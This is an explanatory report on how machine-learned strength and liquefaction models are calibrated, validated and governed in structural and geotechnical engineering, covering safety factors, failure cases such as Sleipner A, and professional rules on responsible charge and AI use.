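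Without a safety factor, the Eurocode 4 formula predicts strengths that these studs exceeded by 33% on average in tests, while CatBoost's predictions were right on average. With the same factor of 1.25, CatBoost therefore allows about a third more load per stud.

Other algorithms did worse. The neural network's predictions had to be cut by 20% before the factor of 1.25 gave the required safety, and those of a single decision tree by 25%. The nine algorithms had similar model errors, but the scatter from materials and dimensions ranged from 0.077 for a random forest to 0.150 for the network and the single tree. Real steel and concrete vary by the same amount for every algorithm, so the difference comes from how sensitive each fitted model is to small changes in its inputs. Degtyarev and Hicks suggest that a large reduction indicates poor generalisation.

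A small reduction is weaker evidence that the model generalises well. A forest whose predictions hardly change with steel strength will show little scatter in this step, even if steel strength affects real studs. The missing scatter should appear in the model error, but only if the analyst measures that error on tests that were not used to train the model.

Degtyarev and Hicks calculated the model error on all the tests, including the 80% they had used for training. CatBoost's RMSE was 10.6 kN on the training tests and 14.8 kN on the held-out tests. Raising the scatter in line with the held-out error lowers the design resistance only from 72% to about 70% of the mean, since much of the scatter comes from the materials. The reduction could be larger in a new laboratory. If CatBoost's scatter there were 0.13, the same as that of a simple formula Degtyarev and others had earlier fitted to these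 tests, the design resistance would be 62% of the mean.

They also followed American practice, which multiplies the resistance by a factor below 1. CatBoost's scatter was 0.065 with measured material strengths and 0.121 with specified strengths, which are all a designer has. Despite the larger scatter, the factor rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80, because real materials are usually stronger than specified and the studs carried 13% more than predicted on average. The American steel code uses 0.65 for studs in components other than beams.

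### Steel-fibre beams

Short steel fibres in concrete hold cracks together and increase a beam's shear strength, but existing formulas predict the increase poorly. On the 82 beams that Olalusi and Awoyera held out, the Model Code 2010 formula underestimated the strength by 24% on average, with a scatter of 0.28. Their random forest had no average bias and a scatter of 0.18.

They derived partial factors for three existing formulas but not for the learned models. They used a simpler expression than Annex D:

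γ = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × V) / μ

Here μ is the average ratio of measured to predicted strength, and V is its coefficient of variation. The factor γ covers only model error, and designers apply it in addition to the usual material factors. The published factors are 1.13 to 1.20, but the expression gives 1.89 to 2.00 with the same statistics. Replacing 0.8 with 0.32 gives the published values. Engineers use 0.32 for a resistance variable of secondary importance, but model error is not secondary in shear. Slobbe and colleagues found that in beams without stirrups, model error generally accounted for more than 90% of the resistance side's influence on reliability.

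With 0.8, the random forest would need a factor of 1.73, compared with 1.89 for the Model Code formula. These factors alone understate the forest's advantage, because much of the formula's safety comes from underestimating the beams' strength. The design resistance would be 58% of the average true strength with the forest and 43% with the formula.

This kind of hidden conservatism probably explains a finding in *Machine Learning and Traditional Approaches in Shear Reliability* (2024), a study of 407 steel-fibre beams. Machine-learned formulas predicted the test results better than traditional ones but were not necessarily more reliable, because they often left too little reserve. An engineer who replaces a conservative formula with an unbiased model and keeps the old safety factor loses the formula's reserve without noticing.

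### Flat slabs and unused safety margins

Lux and colleagues use a learned model to check a code formula rather than replace it. They trained boosted trees on 277 punching tests and held out 120, 82 of them on slabs of realistic thickness and concrete strength. On these 82, the Eurocode 2 formula had a scatter of 0.166 and underestimated the strength by 15% on average, while the learned model had a scatter of 0.104 and an average error of 2%.

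They then took a slab designed to Eurocode 2, varied its dimensions and materials, and calculated the probability that its real resistance would be below the code's design value. They described the real resistance with either the code formula or the learned model, each with its own scatter. The reliability index was higher with the learned model over almost all of the range they examined. They call the excess over the target index a hidden safety margin, and argue that it could allow lower partial factors and slabs with less concrete.

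As a simplified example that includes only model error, suppose both models estimate a slab's average strength at 1,000 kN, and its design resistance is 600 kN. With a scatter of 0.166, the design resistance is 3.0 standard deviations below the median, and the chance that the slab is weaker than this is about 1 in 800. With a scatter of 0.104, it is 4.9 standard deviations below, and the chance is about 1 in 2 million. With this smaller scatter, the designer could raise the design resistance to about 725 kN and still meet the usual target of 3.04 standard deviations.

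The slab is the same in both calculations, and only the engineer's knowledge of it has improved. That justifies a smaller margin, provided the scatter is also 0.104 for slabs outside the database. It may be larger, because the original database contains 73 test series and the random split could put slabs from one series in both the training and test sets. Lux and colleagues allowed for the small number of tests by using the upper end of a confidence interval, 0.120, but then removed an allowance for scatter in the laboratory tests themselves, which reduced the value to 0.109.

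The learned model could still justify a higher design resistance if part of its improvement in scatter were lost on new test series. If its scatter on those series were 0.14, the slab in the example could have a design resistance of about 650 kN, compared with about 600 kN from the code formula's scatter. Testing the model on whole series held out of training would show how much of this gain remains.

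The margin is also uneven. The learned model predicted less resistance than the code formula for slabs with 2% reinforcing steel, and much more where the column was small compared with the slab's depth. Few tests cover either case, and for small columns Lux and colleagues could not tell whether the code was too cautious or the model was wrong. They have not derived a lower factor, and they note that the tests leave out long-term effects, repeated loading and construction faults.

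### A code factor that was too low

Code formulas do not always meet their reliability targets. Slobbe and colleagues checked the current Eurocode 2 formula for shear in members without stirrups against 744 tests. They chose a trial safety factor, used it to design thousands of hypothetical members, and calculated each member's reliability index. They then adjusted the factor until the indices were as close as possible to the target. The best factor was 1.80, and they describe the code's value of 1.5 as about 20% too low.

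The Annex D formula gives nearly the same answer from the model error alone. The tests were on average 13.7% stronger than the Eurocode formula predicts, with a scatter of 0.238. The design resistance is therefore 54% of the prediction, a safety factor of about 1.85. The two calculations treat concrete strength differently, so the agreement is only approximate.

Slobbe and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether the tests represent real members, and they believe that large members and low steel ratios are under-represented. Most of the specimens were less than 500 mm deep. Engineers have also used the formula for many years, which is separate evidence about its safety. A new learned model has no such history, so a low factor in the code is a poor reason to accept a low factor for the model.

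The same study shows a weakness in Annex D, which fixes the sensitivity factor for resistance at 0.8, although the calculated value varied widely between design situations. The best safety factor was 1.59 for members carrying traffic and 1.42 for the other load combinations. Slobbe and colleagues consider this difference small enough to justify a single factor for convenience, and they accept that the fixed 0.8 might work well on average. But an analyst who calibrates a learned model for one kind of structure should check the 0.8 value against the loads on that structure.

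### Scatter that changes across the range

Annex D calculates a single scatter for all the tests, although a model is usually more accurate where it has more data. Suppose that 80% of the tests are on small beams, where the scatter is 0.08, and 20% are on large beams, where it is 0.16. The combined scatter is about 0.10 and the multiplier is 0.73. The large beams need a multiplier of 0.61, so their design resistance is 20% too high, and about 3 in 100 would be weaker than their design value. A multiplier of 0.78 would be enough for the small beams, so using 0.73 wastes some material.

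The analyst can look for this problem by plotting the errors against each input. Olalusi and Awoyera did this and found that existing formulas became less conservative as the distance from the load to the support grew relative to the beam's depth. They found no trend for the learned models, but 82 beams are too few to reveal a modest one. Annex D allows analysts to divide the tests into subsets and calibrate each separately, but the subsets where separate calibration matters most, such as large beams, have the fewest tests.

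### Too few tests in the tail

Most calibrations use no more than a few hundred tests, so a 1-in-850 design value depends on the assumed log-normal shape of the tail. The stud tests suggest that this assumption can be poor for a learned model. One of the 242 studs in normal concrete carried only 66% of the load that CatBoost predicted. With a scatter of 0.065, that is more than six standard deviations below the median, which should happen less than once in a billion tests if the distribution is log-normal.

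The simple formula with a scatter of 0.13 also made a bad prediction, for a stud that carried 70% of the predicted load. That is about 2.8 standard deviations below the median, which is unsurprising among 242 tests. The learned model probably differs because its errors are small on its training tests and larger on the rest, so one coefficient of variation describes neither group. A faulty test could also be responsible. Calculating the scatter only from held-out tests would avoid mixing the two groups, but it would leave about 50 tests for estimating the tail.

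### Jumps in the prediction

Tree models change their predictions in steps, which can be in the wrong direction. Degtyarev and Hicks found that their boosted-tree models did not give smooth curves and that some predicted lower resistance for stronger concrete. For 13 mm studs in lightweight concrete, the predicted resistance fell and then rose. They attribute this to the small number of tests.

This makes the usual design method risky. Engineers often divide the concrete strength by its partial factor before putting it into a formula. With a model that sometimes predicts more resistance for weaker concrete, dividing first could raise the design resistance instead of lowering it. The factor should therefore apply to the model's output. The monotone constraints described earlier would remove these reversals, but not the steps.

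A single step in a resistance formula can raise the safety factor needed for every member designed with it. In the Model Code 2010 shear formula, the resistance drops abruptly when the concrete strength reaches 70 MPa. Slobbe and colleagues found that the formula gave considerably different resistances for beams of 69.9 and 70.1 MPa concrete. When they included concretes of 60 and 80 MPa in the calibration, the best factor rose from 1.36 to 1.50. A boosted model has many steps, most of them smaller, and an analyst can find the large ones only by checking predictions at closely spaced inputs.

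### Replacing the model after approval

A mean correction, a scatter and a safety factor apply only to the fitted model they were calculated for. The nine algorithms for studs were trained on the same data but needed reductions of between 0 and 25%. Retraining an algorithm with more tests produces a new model, which needs its own calibration. Approval of a learned model should therefore identify the exact version, whichever legal route the engineer uses.

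Degtyarev and Hicks put their models in a web application and also released the code, so an engineer can keep a fixed copy. An engineer who has only an online tool may not know whether its developer has changed the model since the calibration.

Each recalibration should also use tests that played no part in choosing between earlier versions. New structural tests are expensive, so a developer can retrain a model far more often than anyone can check it properly. An updated model may assign a lower resistance to members already built. A revised code formula can do the same, but EN 1990 went 21 years between editions, while a developer could retrain a model every month.

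## What can go wrong when a learned model enters a design decision?

The calibrations for studs, beams and slabs were research exercises, and there is little evidence that practising engineers design anything with learned models yet. Surveys give only a rough idea of how many use models that predict strength or ground failure, because they ask about AI in general, including chatbots and document search. In one survey reported by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025), 27% of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals used AI in their operations, while 52% still used paper during design. In another, which ASCE (2025) covered the same month, firms were mainly using or trying AI to automate documents and speed up design work. *A Transformative Era*, a report by the US structural engineers' council NCSEA, found that almost 30% of respondents used AI tools weekly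 or daily, for tasks from administration to design optimisation.

In concrete mix design, the British and American studies described earlier showed that industrial records are good enough to train on. But both predicted the results of tests that laboratories had already done, and neither went as far as having a producer release a mix because of a prediction. Site characterisation is at a similar stage, since the airport and Dutch benchmarks used ground that engineers had already investigated. In monitoring, one team has predicted settlement in real time during tunnelling. Esteghamati and colleagues found that structural engineering researchers usually stop at a proof of concept and rarely deploy their models.

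Regional hazard mapping has gone furthest in using learned models. After an earthquake, the US Geological Survey estimates where the ground has probably liquefied from a regression on five inputs: the peak velocity of the shaking, distance to water, annual rainfall, groundwater depth and the stiffness of the top 30 metres of ground. This regression is barely machine learning, but Sanger and colleagues built tree models to improve on it. They calculated the predictions in advance for the whole world and the full range of possible earthquakes, so users only have to look them up. They also supply maps showing where nearby soil tests have influenced the predictions.

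There is almost no evidence that learned models are used for final design checks. In *Why "AI" Models for Predicting Soil Liquefaction have been Ignored*, Maurer and Sanger (2025) knew of no geotechnical engineer who had used an AI liquefaction model in practice, and of no building code, design manual or textbook that mentioned one. Their review first appeared in 2023, so it will not cover any recent uses.

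### Why engineers ignored 75 liquefaction models

Maurer and Sanger read 75 publications, the earliest from 1993, that each developed at least one AI model of liquefaction or its effects. On average, other researchers cited each paper fewer than four times a year, compared with 76 times a year for each of ten standard methods.

Sixty-seven percent of the papers never compared their model with a method that engineers already use. Some of the others compared theirs with an outdated method, or with a combination of parts from several standard ones. One group counted any predicted displacement within 50% of the measured value as a success. Maurer and Sanger concede that the standard methods for predicting the onset of liquefaction were also not tested against rivals when they were new, although later studies have tested them.

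Even a published comparison needs careful reading. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (Naser, 2025) compares a machine-learned formula for the strength of concrete-filled steel tubes with three design codes, on more than 1,200 tests, and concludes that the learned formula did best. Its RMSE was 385, against 1,033 for the American code but 348 for Eurocode 4. Eurocode 4 also had lower average absolute error and scatter, and the learned formula did better than Eurocode 4 only on average bias.

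More than 90% of the liquefaction papers scored their models by accuracy, and over half of those gave no other measure. Accuracy is especially misleading here because the case histories contain too many sites that liquefied, whereas most sites don't liquefy in a real earthquake.

About half the models were built from fewer than 250 data points, and 11% from fewer than 75. Researchers usually keep 10–20% of the data for testing, so many test sets had only 10 to 40 cases. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 40 cases has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so getting two or three more cases right than another model is very weak evidence that it is more accurate. Only one of the 75 papers tested for statistical significance. Several papers reported accuracies of 99% or 100%, although standard methods score roughly 70–85% with the same inputs, and some of these papers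 had no test set.

Maurer and Sanger doubt that some of the models could have helped even with better testing. About 7% were trained to reproduce the output of a standard method, so they need the same inputs and can never outperform it. Another 13% fitted a new boundary between liquefied and unliquefied cases, usually on a two-variable chart, where an engineer could draw one by eye.

About 55% of the studies gave the algorithm the raw measurements behind the standard method, so it had to learn the mechanics from a few hundred cases. This discards a lot of knowledge that standard methods include, such as a factor for how the stress from shaking changes with depth. One version of that factor comes from 422,400 simulations.

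The writing also put engineers off. The papers describe algorithms inspired by grey wolves, fireflies and antlion larvae, and mostly apply them to the same small sets of case histories. Only 10 of the 75 papers supplied the model. A random forest or neural network can't be written as a short equation, so other engineers could not use these models without the code. Two more papers offered the model on request, but Maurer and Sanger asked and received nothing.

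They do think some models deserve wider use. For regional maps, they pick Todorovic and Silva's 2022 model, which uses six mapped inputs and beat the US Geological Survey's equation in testing. They also pick a 2022 model by Geyin and colleagues that predicts cone test results from 12 mapped variables and then applies standard liquefaction mechanics. This model performed at least as well as the Survey's equation and is available as a Windows program.

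For effects at the surface, where the mechanics are less well understood, they recommend Oommen and Baise's 2010 model, which outperformed a standard lateral-spreading equation using the same inputs. They also recommend Rateria and Maurer's 2022 update of an older chart, based on 14,400 data points. They list Durante and Rathje's 2021 model too, but warn that it needs more work before anyone uses it elsewhere. It was trained on data from the Christchurch earthquake, and other models later trained on data from that earthquake predicted lower risk under stronger shaking. Maurer co-wrote two of the recommended papers, so he is not a neutral judge, but the code for most of the models is available for other researchers to test.

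*On the Underutilization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Geotechnical Practice* (2024) extends the argument to the rest of geotechnical engineering, but it uses the same 75 papers, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Uses ranked by consequence

The harm a wrong prediction can do depends on how the engineer uses it. The uses below run from least to most serious.

| Use | Example | Effect of a wrong prediction | What could catch it |
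|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Choosing which mixes to cast, or which districts to investigate first | Wasted tests, or a dangerous case that nobody looks at again | Tests on some of the rejected cases |
| Second opinion | Running a model beside the code formula | Little, if the engineer keeps the lower value | The code formula |
| Input to a conventional check | Predicting clay strength from a cone test, then calculating a foundation's capacity | The error carries through to the capacity | Laboratory tests on the same soil |
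| Sole basis of a design | Sizing a beam from a predicted shear strength alone | The whole error reaches the structure | Only the safety factor |

Screening with a learned model can be unsafe because the sites it clears get no further check. The liquefaction classifier in the earlier example, with a recall of 0.75, would clear 50 of the 200 sites that later liquefied.

A learned model used as a second opinion is safe only while it can't raise the capacity. If a designer relied on the model's smaller scatter to raise a flat slab's design resistance, the slab's safety would depend on the model. A tool's use can shift to one lower in this table without anyone deciding that it should.

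### Wrong answers without a warning

A learned model returns a number for almost any inputs. The random forest described earlier predicts the same shear stress for a 2-metre beam as for a 1-metre beam, and nothing in its output shows that the value for the 2-metre beam is a guess.

Code formulas have this fault too, since an engineer can put a 2-metre beam into any shear formula. But a formula is short and public, so other engineers can find its mistakes. For example, Naser prints a learned formula for concrete strength, 13.64 divided by 1.36 to the power of the water–cement ratio. Its result can never exceed 13.64, which in megapascals is far below the strength of ordinary structural concrete, so the formula must contain a misprint or a change of units. An engineer can see that in a minute, but could not find the same mistake by reading a model made of several hundred decision trees.

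Finite element software, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each, resembles a learned model in that the engineer can't follow the calculation by hand. CROSS, a British scheme that collects confidential reports of safety concerns, published a case in which a designer had modelled a blockwork wall as concrete. This gave far too favourable results for the slab beneath, and the under-designed slab was built in a large house.

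The most expensive precedent is Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform whose concrete base sank in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991. It shows how an unverified result can get through a careful design process. The errors came from conventional software and a code formula, so the case is not evidence of how often learned models fail.

*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a structure 110 metres high made of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular shafts where the cells met, called tricells, were open to the sea, so their walls had to resist the full water pressure. The crew was lowering the base into the water to prepare for fitting the deck when a tricell wall failed under a head of about 65 metres of water. The base sank about 18 minutes later, and all 22 people on board got off unhurt (Lindberg, *Sleipner A GBS*). The total loss was about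 $700 million.

The finite element analysis of the whole structure underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, according to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, so the real stresses were nearly twice the calculated ones. The Norwegian concrete code also overestimated how much compression helps a wall to resist shear. Its formula predicted failure at 120 metres, above the 105 metres needed for a safety factor of 1.5. Together, these errors led the designers to leave out the stirrups that would have strengthened the wall. When Collins and colleagues re-analysed the wall with software based on their own shear tests, it predicted failure at 62 metres.

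The design software had checked several thousand locations under several hundred loadings and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high, it did not pick the ends of the tricell walls, so engineers did not do the hand check that might have exposed the error. The designers' formal quality assurance also missed the problem.

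Correcting the software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand with methods from the slide-rule era. Most of it was built before new computer results were ready. Collins and colleagues advise always doing simple hand calculations, however sophisticated the software. An engineer using a learned model could likewise compare its prediction with the design-code formula and investigate any large difference.

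### Checking less because the tool is usually right

People tend to check a tool less once it has been right many times. In the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Can you trust your AI assistant?*, an engineer admits to this tendency and to finding it hard to think beyond the answer on the screen. By contrast, 89% of respondents to a company survey, Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), said they verify every AI result. Both sources concern AI tools in general, and neither measured what engineers actually do.

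An invented example shows why the habit matters. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous error in 5 designs out of 100, and a reviewer who checks every design catches 90% of the errors. One finished design in 200 is then dangerous. The firm switches to a better tool that makes a dangerous error in only one design out of 100, and the reviewer, reassured, starts checking one design in five. About one finished design in 120 is now dangerous, a higher rate than before, even though the new tool makes one-fifth as many errors.

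Engineers who work through a code formula by hand see each step, which keeps them checking, but this protection is weakening. The British Constructional Steelwork Association's *President's Column September 2025* (2025) notes that the latest design standards assume computer analysis and don't always suit simple hand checks. Firms usually check finite element results with a second engineer or a second program.

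IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that a senior engineer review any design made with AI tools. It also advises firms not to give these tools to their most junior engineers until those engineers have shown that they understand the process themselves. Otherwise, firms may end up with no one able to do the review.

### One error in many structures

A flaw in a shared model affects every structure designed with it, whereas the mistakes of engineers working separately are scattered. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a 1% chance of a serious design flaw. If the flaws are independent, about 10 buildings will have one, and almost never more than 20. If the flaw would instead come from one model used to design them all, there is a 99% chance that no building has it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but a city can cope with ten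 badly damaged buildings after an earthquake far more easily than with a thousand. EN 1990's reliability target for a member does not distinguish between the two cases, because it applies to one member at a time.

Code formulas carry this risk on the largest scale. If the Eurocode 2 factor for beams without stirrups is too low, as Slobbe and colleagues calculated, it is too low in every country that uses it. Thousands of engineers and researchers can guard against this by examining the formula, testing it on new beams and pressing the committee to change it.

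Design software can also give many users the same error. CROSS (2026) published a report from an engineer who found wrong data for a steel section in a design program's database, where any user could have selected it. An engineer can catch this kind of error by repeating the check in a program with a separate database.

A learned model is harder to check independently. Mike Borzoni points out in IStructE's *Digital reflections* that companies using the same models and asking the same questions will get the same outcomes. Changing the algorithm may not help, since models trained on the same tests can share an error, as two of Kumar's settlement networks did. A code formula fitted to those tests is only a partly independent check. A new test or a formula based on mechanics is a better one.

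One advantage of a shared error is that someone only has to find it once. Firms can then correct it everywhere, provided they know where they used the model. IStructE recommends that firms have a way to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects it may have affected.

### Changes that nobody notices

A model can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose a concrete plant switches cement supplier and the strength of its concrete falls by 4 MPa. The recipe is the same, so the model still predicts the old strength. If individual tests have a standard deviation of 5 MPa, the average of ten has a standard error of about 1.6 MPa, and the drop is 2.5 times that. A producer who logs the difference between predicted and measured strength would probably notice within about ten batches.

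Engineers can measure settlement as a building goes up, but they don't load finished beams to failure, and they learn whether a site liquefies only after a strong earthquake. A capacity model could therefore be wrong for decades before anyone found out. Esteghamati and colleagues write that models fail in use because, among other reasons, the input data change or an input used in training isn't available when an engineer needs a prediction. They cite researchers who believe that a one-off test is not enough and that users must keep checking a model against local results.

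A code formula changes only when a committee publishes a new edition, and the engineer's calculations can state which edition applies. Software changes more often, but failing to update it is also a risk. The Structural Engineer (2025) published a CROSS report about outdated software that may be giving unsafe results. Similarly, IStructE says that an AI tool that designs to the first-generation Eurocodes may need retiring when the second generation takes effect. It also recommends version control for datasets, so that a firm can go back to an earlier copy if bad data get in.

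### Searching for the best design

Learned models are fast, so an engineer can use one to compare hundreds of designs and pick the one with the best predicted performance. This tends to select designs whose performance the model overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse, which Upadhye found with concrete mixes.

Suppose 100 designs all have a true capacity of 1,000 kN. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10%. Any one prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that a given prediction is less than z standard deviations too high is Φ(z), so the chance that this is true of all 100 is

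P = Φ(z)¹⁰⁰

If a learned model predicts the capacity of 100 designs that all have a true capacity of 1,000 kN, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100 kN, the largest error has a median of 2.46 standard deviations and a mean of about 2.5. The design with the highest prediction therefore has a predicted capacity of about 1,250 kN on average, 25% too high, although it is no stronger than the other 99.

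| Designs compared | Average error of the best-looking one, in standard deviations | Overestimate with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32% |

An ordinary safety factor does not allow for the error introduced by choosing the design with the highest predicted strength. Annex D sets design values so that about one member in 850 will be weaker than its design value. If an engineer chooses this way among 100 equally strong designs and the scatter is all model error, the chance that the chosen one is weaker than its design value is 1 − (1 − 1/850)¹⁰⁰, or about one in nine.

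The effect is smaller when the designs' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that with three options, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. Their 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

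The effect is also smaller when errors are correlated, as they usually are among similar designs. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the 25%. However, a search tends to move towards unusual designs, where a model has little data. *WingBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that design aircraft wings, reports that the learned model's errors varied most away from its data.

One way to measure the harm from such a search is regret, which *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) defines as the true value lost by trusting the model's choice. In the example the regret is zero because all 100 designs are equally strong, but the engineer has the wrong capacity for the chosen design. The engineer can correct this by recalculating the capacity with a method whose errors are unrelated to the model's. Because the search did not select for that method's errors, they still average zero.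 The baseline searches in *WingBench* follow a stricter rule and recommend only designs they have already evaluated.

Code formulas are just as open to the problem, and many have more scatter than 10%. Engineers working by hand were partly protected because they compared only a few schemes. BCSA describes an AI program that designed a portal frame, a type of steel frame common in warehouses, by trying different section sizes and running code checks until it found the lightest design. The result was 15% lighter than an experienced designer's version and met every requirement of the standard for its members, but an experienced designer who examined it closely judged it unsafe. BCSA doesn't explain what was wrong with the frame, so the case is hard to assess.

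Naser describes a milder version, in which the optimum is safe by calculation but impractical to build. The search was for a concrete-filled steel column that used little material and could resist fire for at least 120 minutes. The result was a circular column 380 mm in diameter with a fire resistance of 137 minutes, but no manufacturer makes a standard tube of that size. In the fire formula Naser used, resistance rises with diameter to the power of 2.5, so the next common size down, 356 mm, would last only about 116 minutes and miss the 120-minute requirement. The next size up, 406 mm, passes but uses about 14% more material, which may be more than the search had saved.

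The problem arose because the search had no rule about which tubes exist. Prediction error was not the cause, since the fire resistance came from a formula in an American standard. Naser suggests restricting the search to standard sections and adding limits for fabrication and assembly. That would solve the column problem, but it would not remove the 25% overestimate, since all 100 designs in that example could be buildable.

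### Incident reports

No published CROSS report appears to involve a learned model. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes an IStructE review of more than 900 CROSS reports, which found that 43% involved digital processes. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in digital building models and other modelling for 13%, and incorrect use of monitoring methods for 8%. The published breakdown has no category for AI.

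The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that learned models are safe. Few engineers use them in design, reporting is voluntary, and a model that overestimates strength may cause no visible damage until an extreme load occurs. Investigators might also not realise that a learned model was involved, because a drawing doesn't show how the engineer arrived at the sizes. BCSA's president encourages project teams to tell the supply chain when a design comes from AI, so that others know to check it.

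## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

In the United States and Canada, the engineer who seals a drawing is responsible for the sizes on it, even if the drawing doesn't show which tool produced them. Most of the rules that now apply to machine learning models are interpretations of that engineer's existing duties.

### Licences, seals and responsible charge

Each American state has a board that licenses engineers, usually after an accredited degree, two exams and about four years of experience. The boards' national council, NCEES, publishes a model law for states to copy. Its definition of engineering practice covers work that needs engineering education, training and experience and could affect public health, safety or welfare (reprinted in California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists, 2026, July meeting papers).

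A licensed engineer puts a personal seal on final drawings and reports, and building departments generally reject structural drawings without one. Engineers may seal only work that was under their responsible charge. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition of responsible charge. Under that definition, the engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and must make the decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design does not meet this standard.

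Boards rely heavily on complaints to find bad work. Complaints work poorly for finding errors in a strength model, which can stay hidden for decades. In the year to June 2026, the California board completed 449 complaint investigations and sent 17 of them for formal discipline. Cases that reached a final disciplinary decision took 841 days on average.

Other countries divide responsibility differently. British law protects titles such as Chartered Engineer but lets anyone do most engineering work, with exceptions such as the design of large reservoirs. British designers are liable mainly under contracts, negligence law and building regulations. In Australia the rules vary by state, and Queensland requires engineers to register or work under a registered engineer.

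### What the professional bodies say

ASCE's *Policy Statement 573*, which the society's board adopted in July 2024, states that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement or be held accountable. Civil engineers therefore remain responsible for planning, design, construction and operation. The policy gives no method for checking an AI result.

NSPE also wants the people who build the tools to be accountable. *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) applied to anyone who designs, develops or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety. The version now on the NSPE website also covers those who deploy such systems, and holds all of them to the standards of professional licensure. In it, NSPE also asks developers to treat upgrades as carefully as the first launch, which for a machine learning model would mean checking each retrained version. In advice to the US standards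 agency NIST, NSPE proposed giving a licensed engineer or certified person the authority to approve or reject an AI project.

NSPE is a voluntary society and cannot impose its position. It is also unclear how the position applies to published research. A university team that posts a beam-strength model does not directly affect public safety until an engineer uses it, whereas a company that sells the same model as a design service does. A licence alone would not prove that a developer was competent, since a structural engineer can qualify without ever validating a machine learning model.

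Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, requires licensed professionals to validate and authenticate any AI product they create in their practice (*Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). This duty does not apply to unlicensed software developers.

### An ethics case about AI-drafted documents

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review issues advisory opinions on ethics cases. Case 24-2 concerns an environmental engineer whose usual reviewer had retired. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report closely against journal articles but only skimmed the plans. The client was satisfied with most of the report but found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations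 required.

The board answered three questions:

- **Was it ethical to use AI for the report?** Partly. Engineer A was competent and checked the text, but had put the client's information into an open AI tool without permission and had left out technical citations.
- **Was it ethical to use AI for the design documents?** Using the tool was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the documents.
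- **Did Engineer A have to tell the client?** No, unless the contract required it. The board still recommends considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

In its discussion, the board argues that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to credit other people's work, which does not fit well with its third answer.

The case applies only partly to machine learning models. The client found the errors by reading the plans, but a reader cannot tell whether a predicted capacity of 391 kilonewtons is right by looking at it. The equivalent of Engineer A's work on the report would be a second calculation by another method, or a test, together with a review of how the developer validated the model.

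The board compares using AI to giving a problem to an intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints, challenges the recommendation and makes sure to understand it. But an intern can explain a calculation and redo it under a different assumption, while a boosted-tree model produces a prediction without reasons. A SHAP chart shows only how each input moved that prediction.

Responsible charge over the tool is the more useful idea for learned models. An engineer who chooses the model, knows which tests it was trained on, sets the inputs and decides how to use the result is taking part in the design, while one who looks over finished member sizes from an online service is close to doing the after-the-fact review that NSPE's definition rules out.

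The case for not telling clients which software was used is weaker for learned models. The board treats AI like other design software, and few clients expect to hear which program analysed their frame. But if an engineer uses a model to justify less material than the code formula requires, the client's risk changes, which is a good reason to tell them.

### North Carolina's reproduction requirement

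North Carolina's licensing board sets the strictest condition in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). A licensee who uses AI must control the work directly, oversee the data that go into the tool and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The board approved this as a guideline but based it on conduct rules that bind every licensed person and firm in the state, as Eben explains in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*.

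On a strict reading, the engineer must be able to get the same number without AI. The headed studs described earlier were on average 33% stronger than the Eurocode 4 formula predicts, so where the learned model predicts 100 kilonewtons, the formula would typically give about 75. The engineer cannot reproduce the 100 with that formula, and a formula that could reproduce it would make the model unnecessary. A model fitted to tests could then only supplement a conventional calculation, for instance by suggesting sizes or flagging a result that looks odd.

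A model that imitates a slow simulation can meet the strict reading more easily. The engineer can use the model to search thousands of cases, then run the original simulation on the chosen design and compare the results. Under this reading, the requirement therefore allows learned models that save time but rules out those whose advantage is accuracy.

"Output" could also be read more loosely as the engineer's conclusion, such as that a particular beam is strong enough. Under this reading, an engineer could use a learned model to compare 100 beam sizes, then show by the code formula that the chosen one passes. The guidelines give this reading some support, because a later passage says the licensee should be able to understand and replicate results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. The code formula would still set the capacity, so the project would not benefit from the model's smaller scatter.

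If the engineer only had to reproduce the arithmetic, the check would prove only that the software ran the model correctly. A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic for a set of 100 trees with up to six levels of splits, which needs at most 600 comparisons and a sum. A printed formula found by an algorithm would pass even more easily, including Naser's formula for concrete strength, which appears to contain an error.

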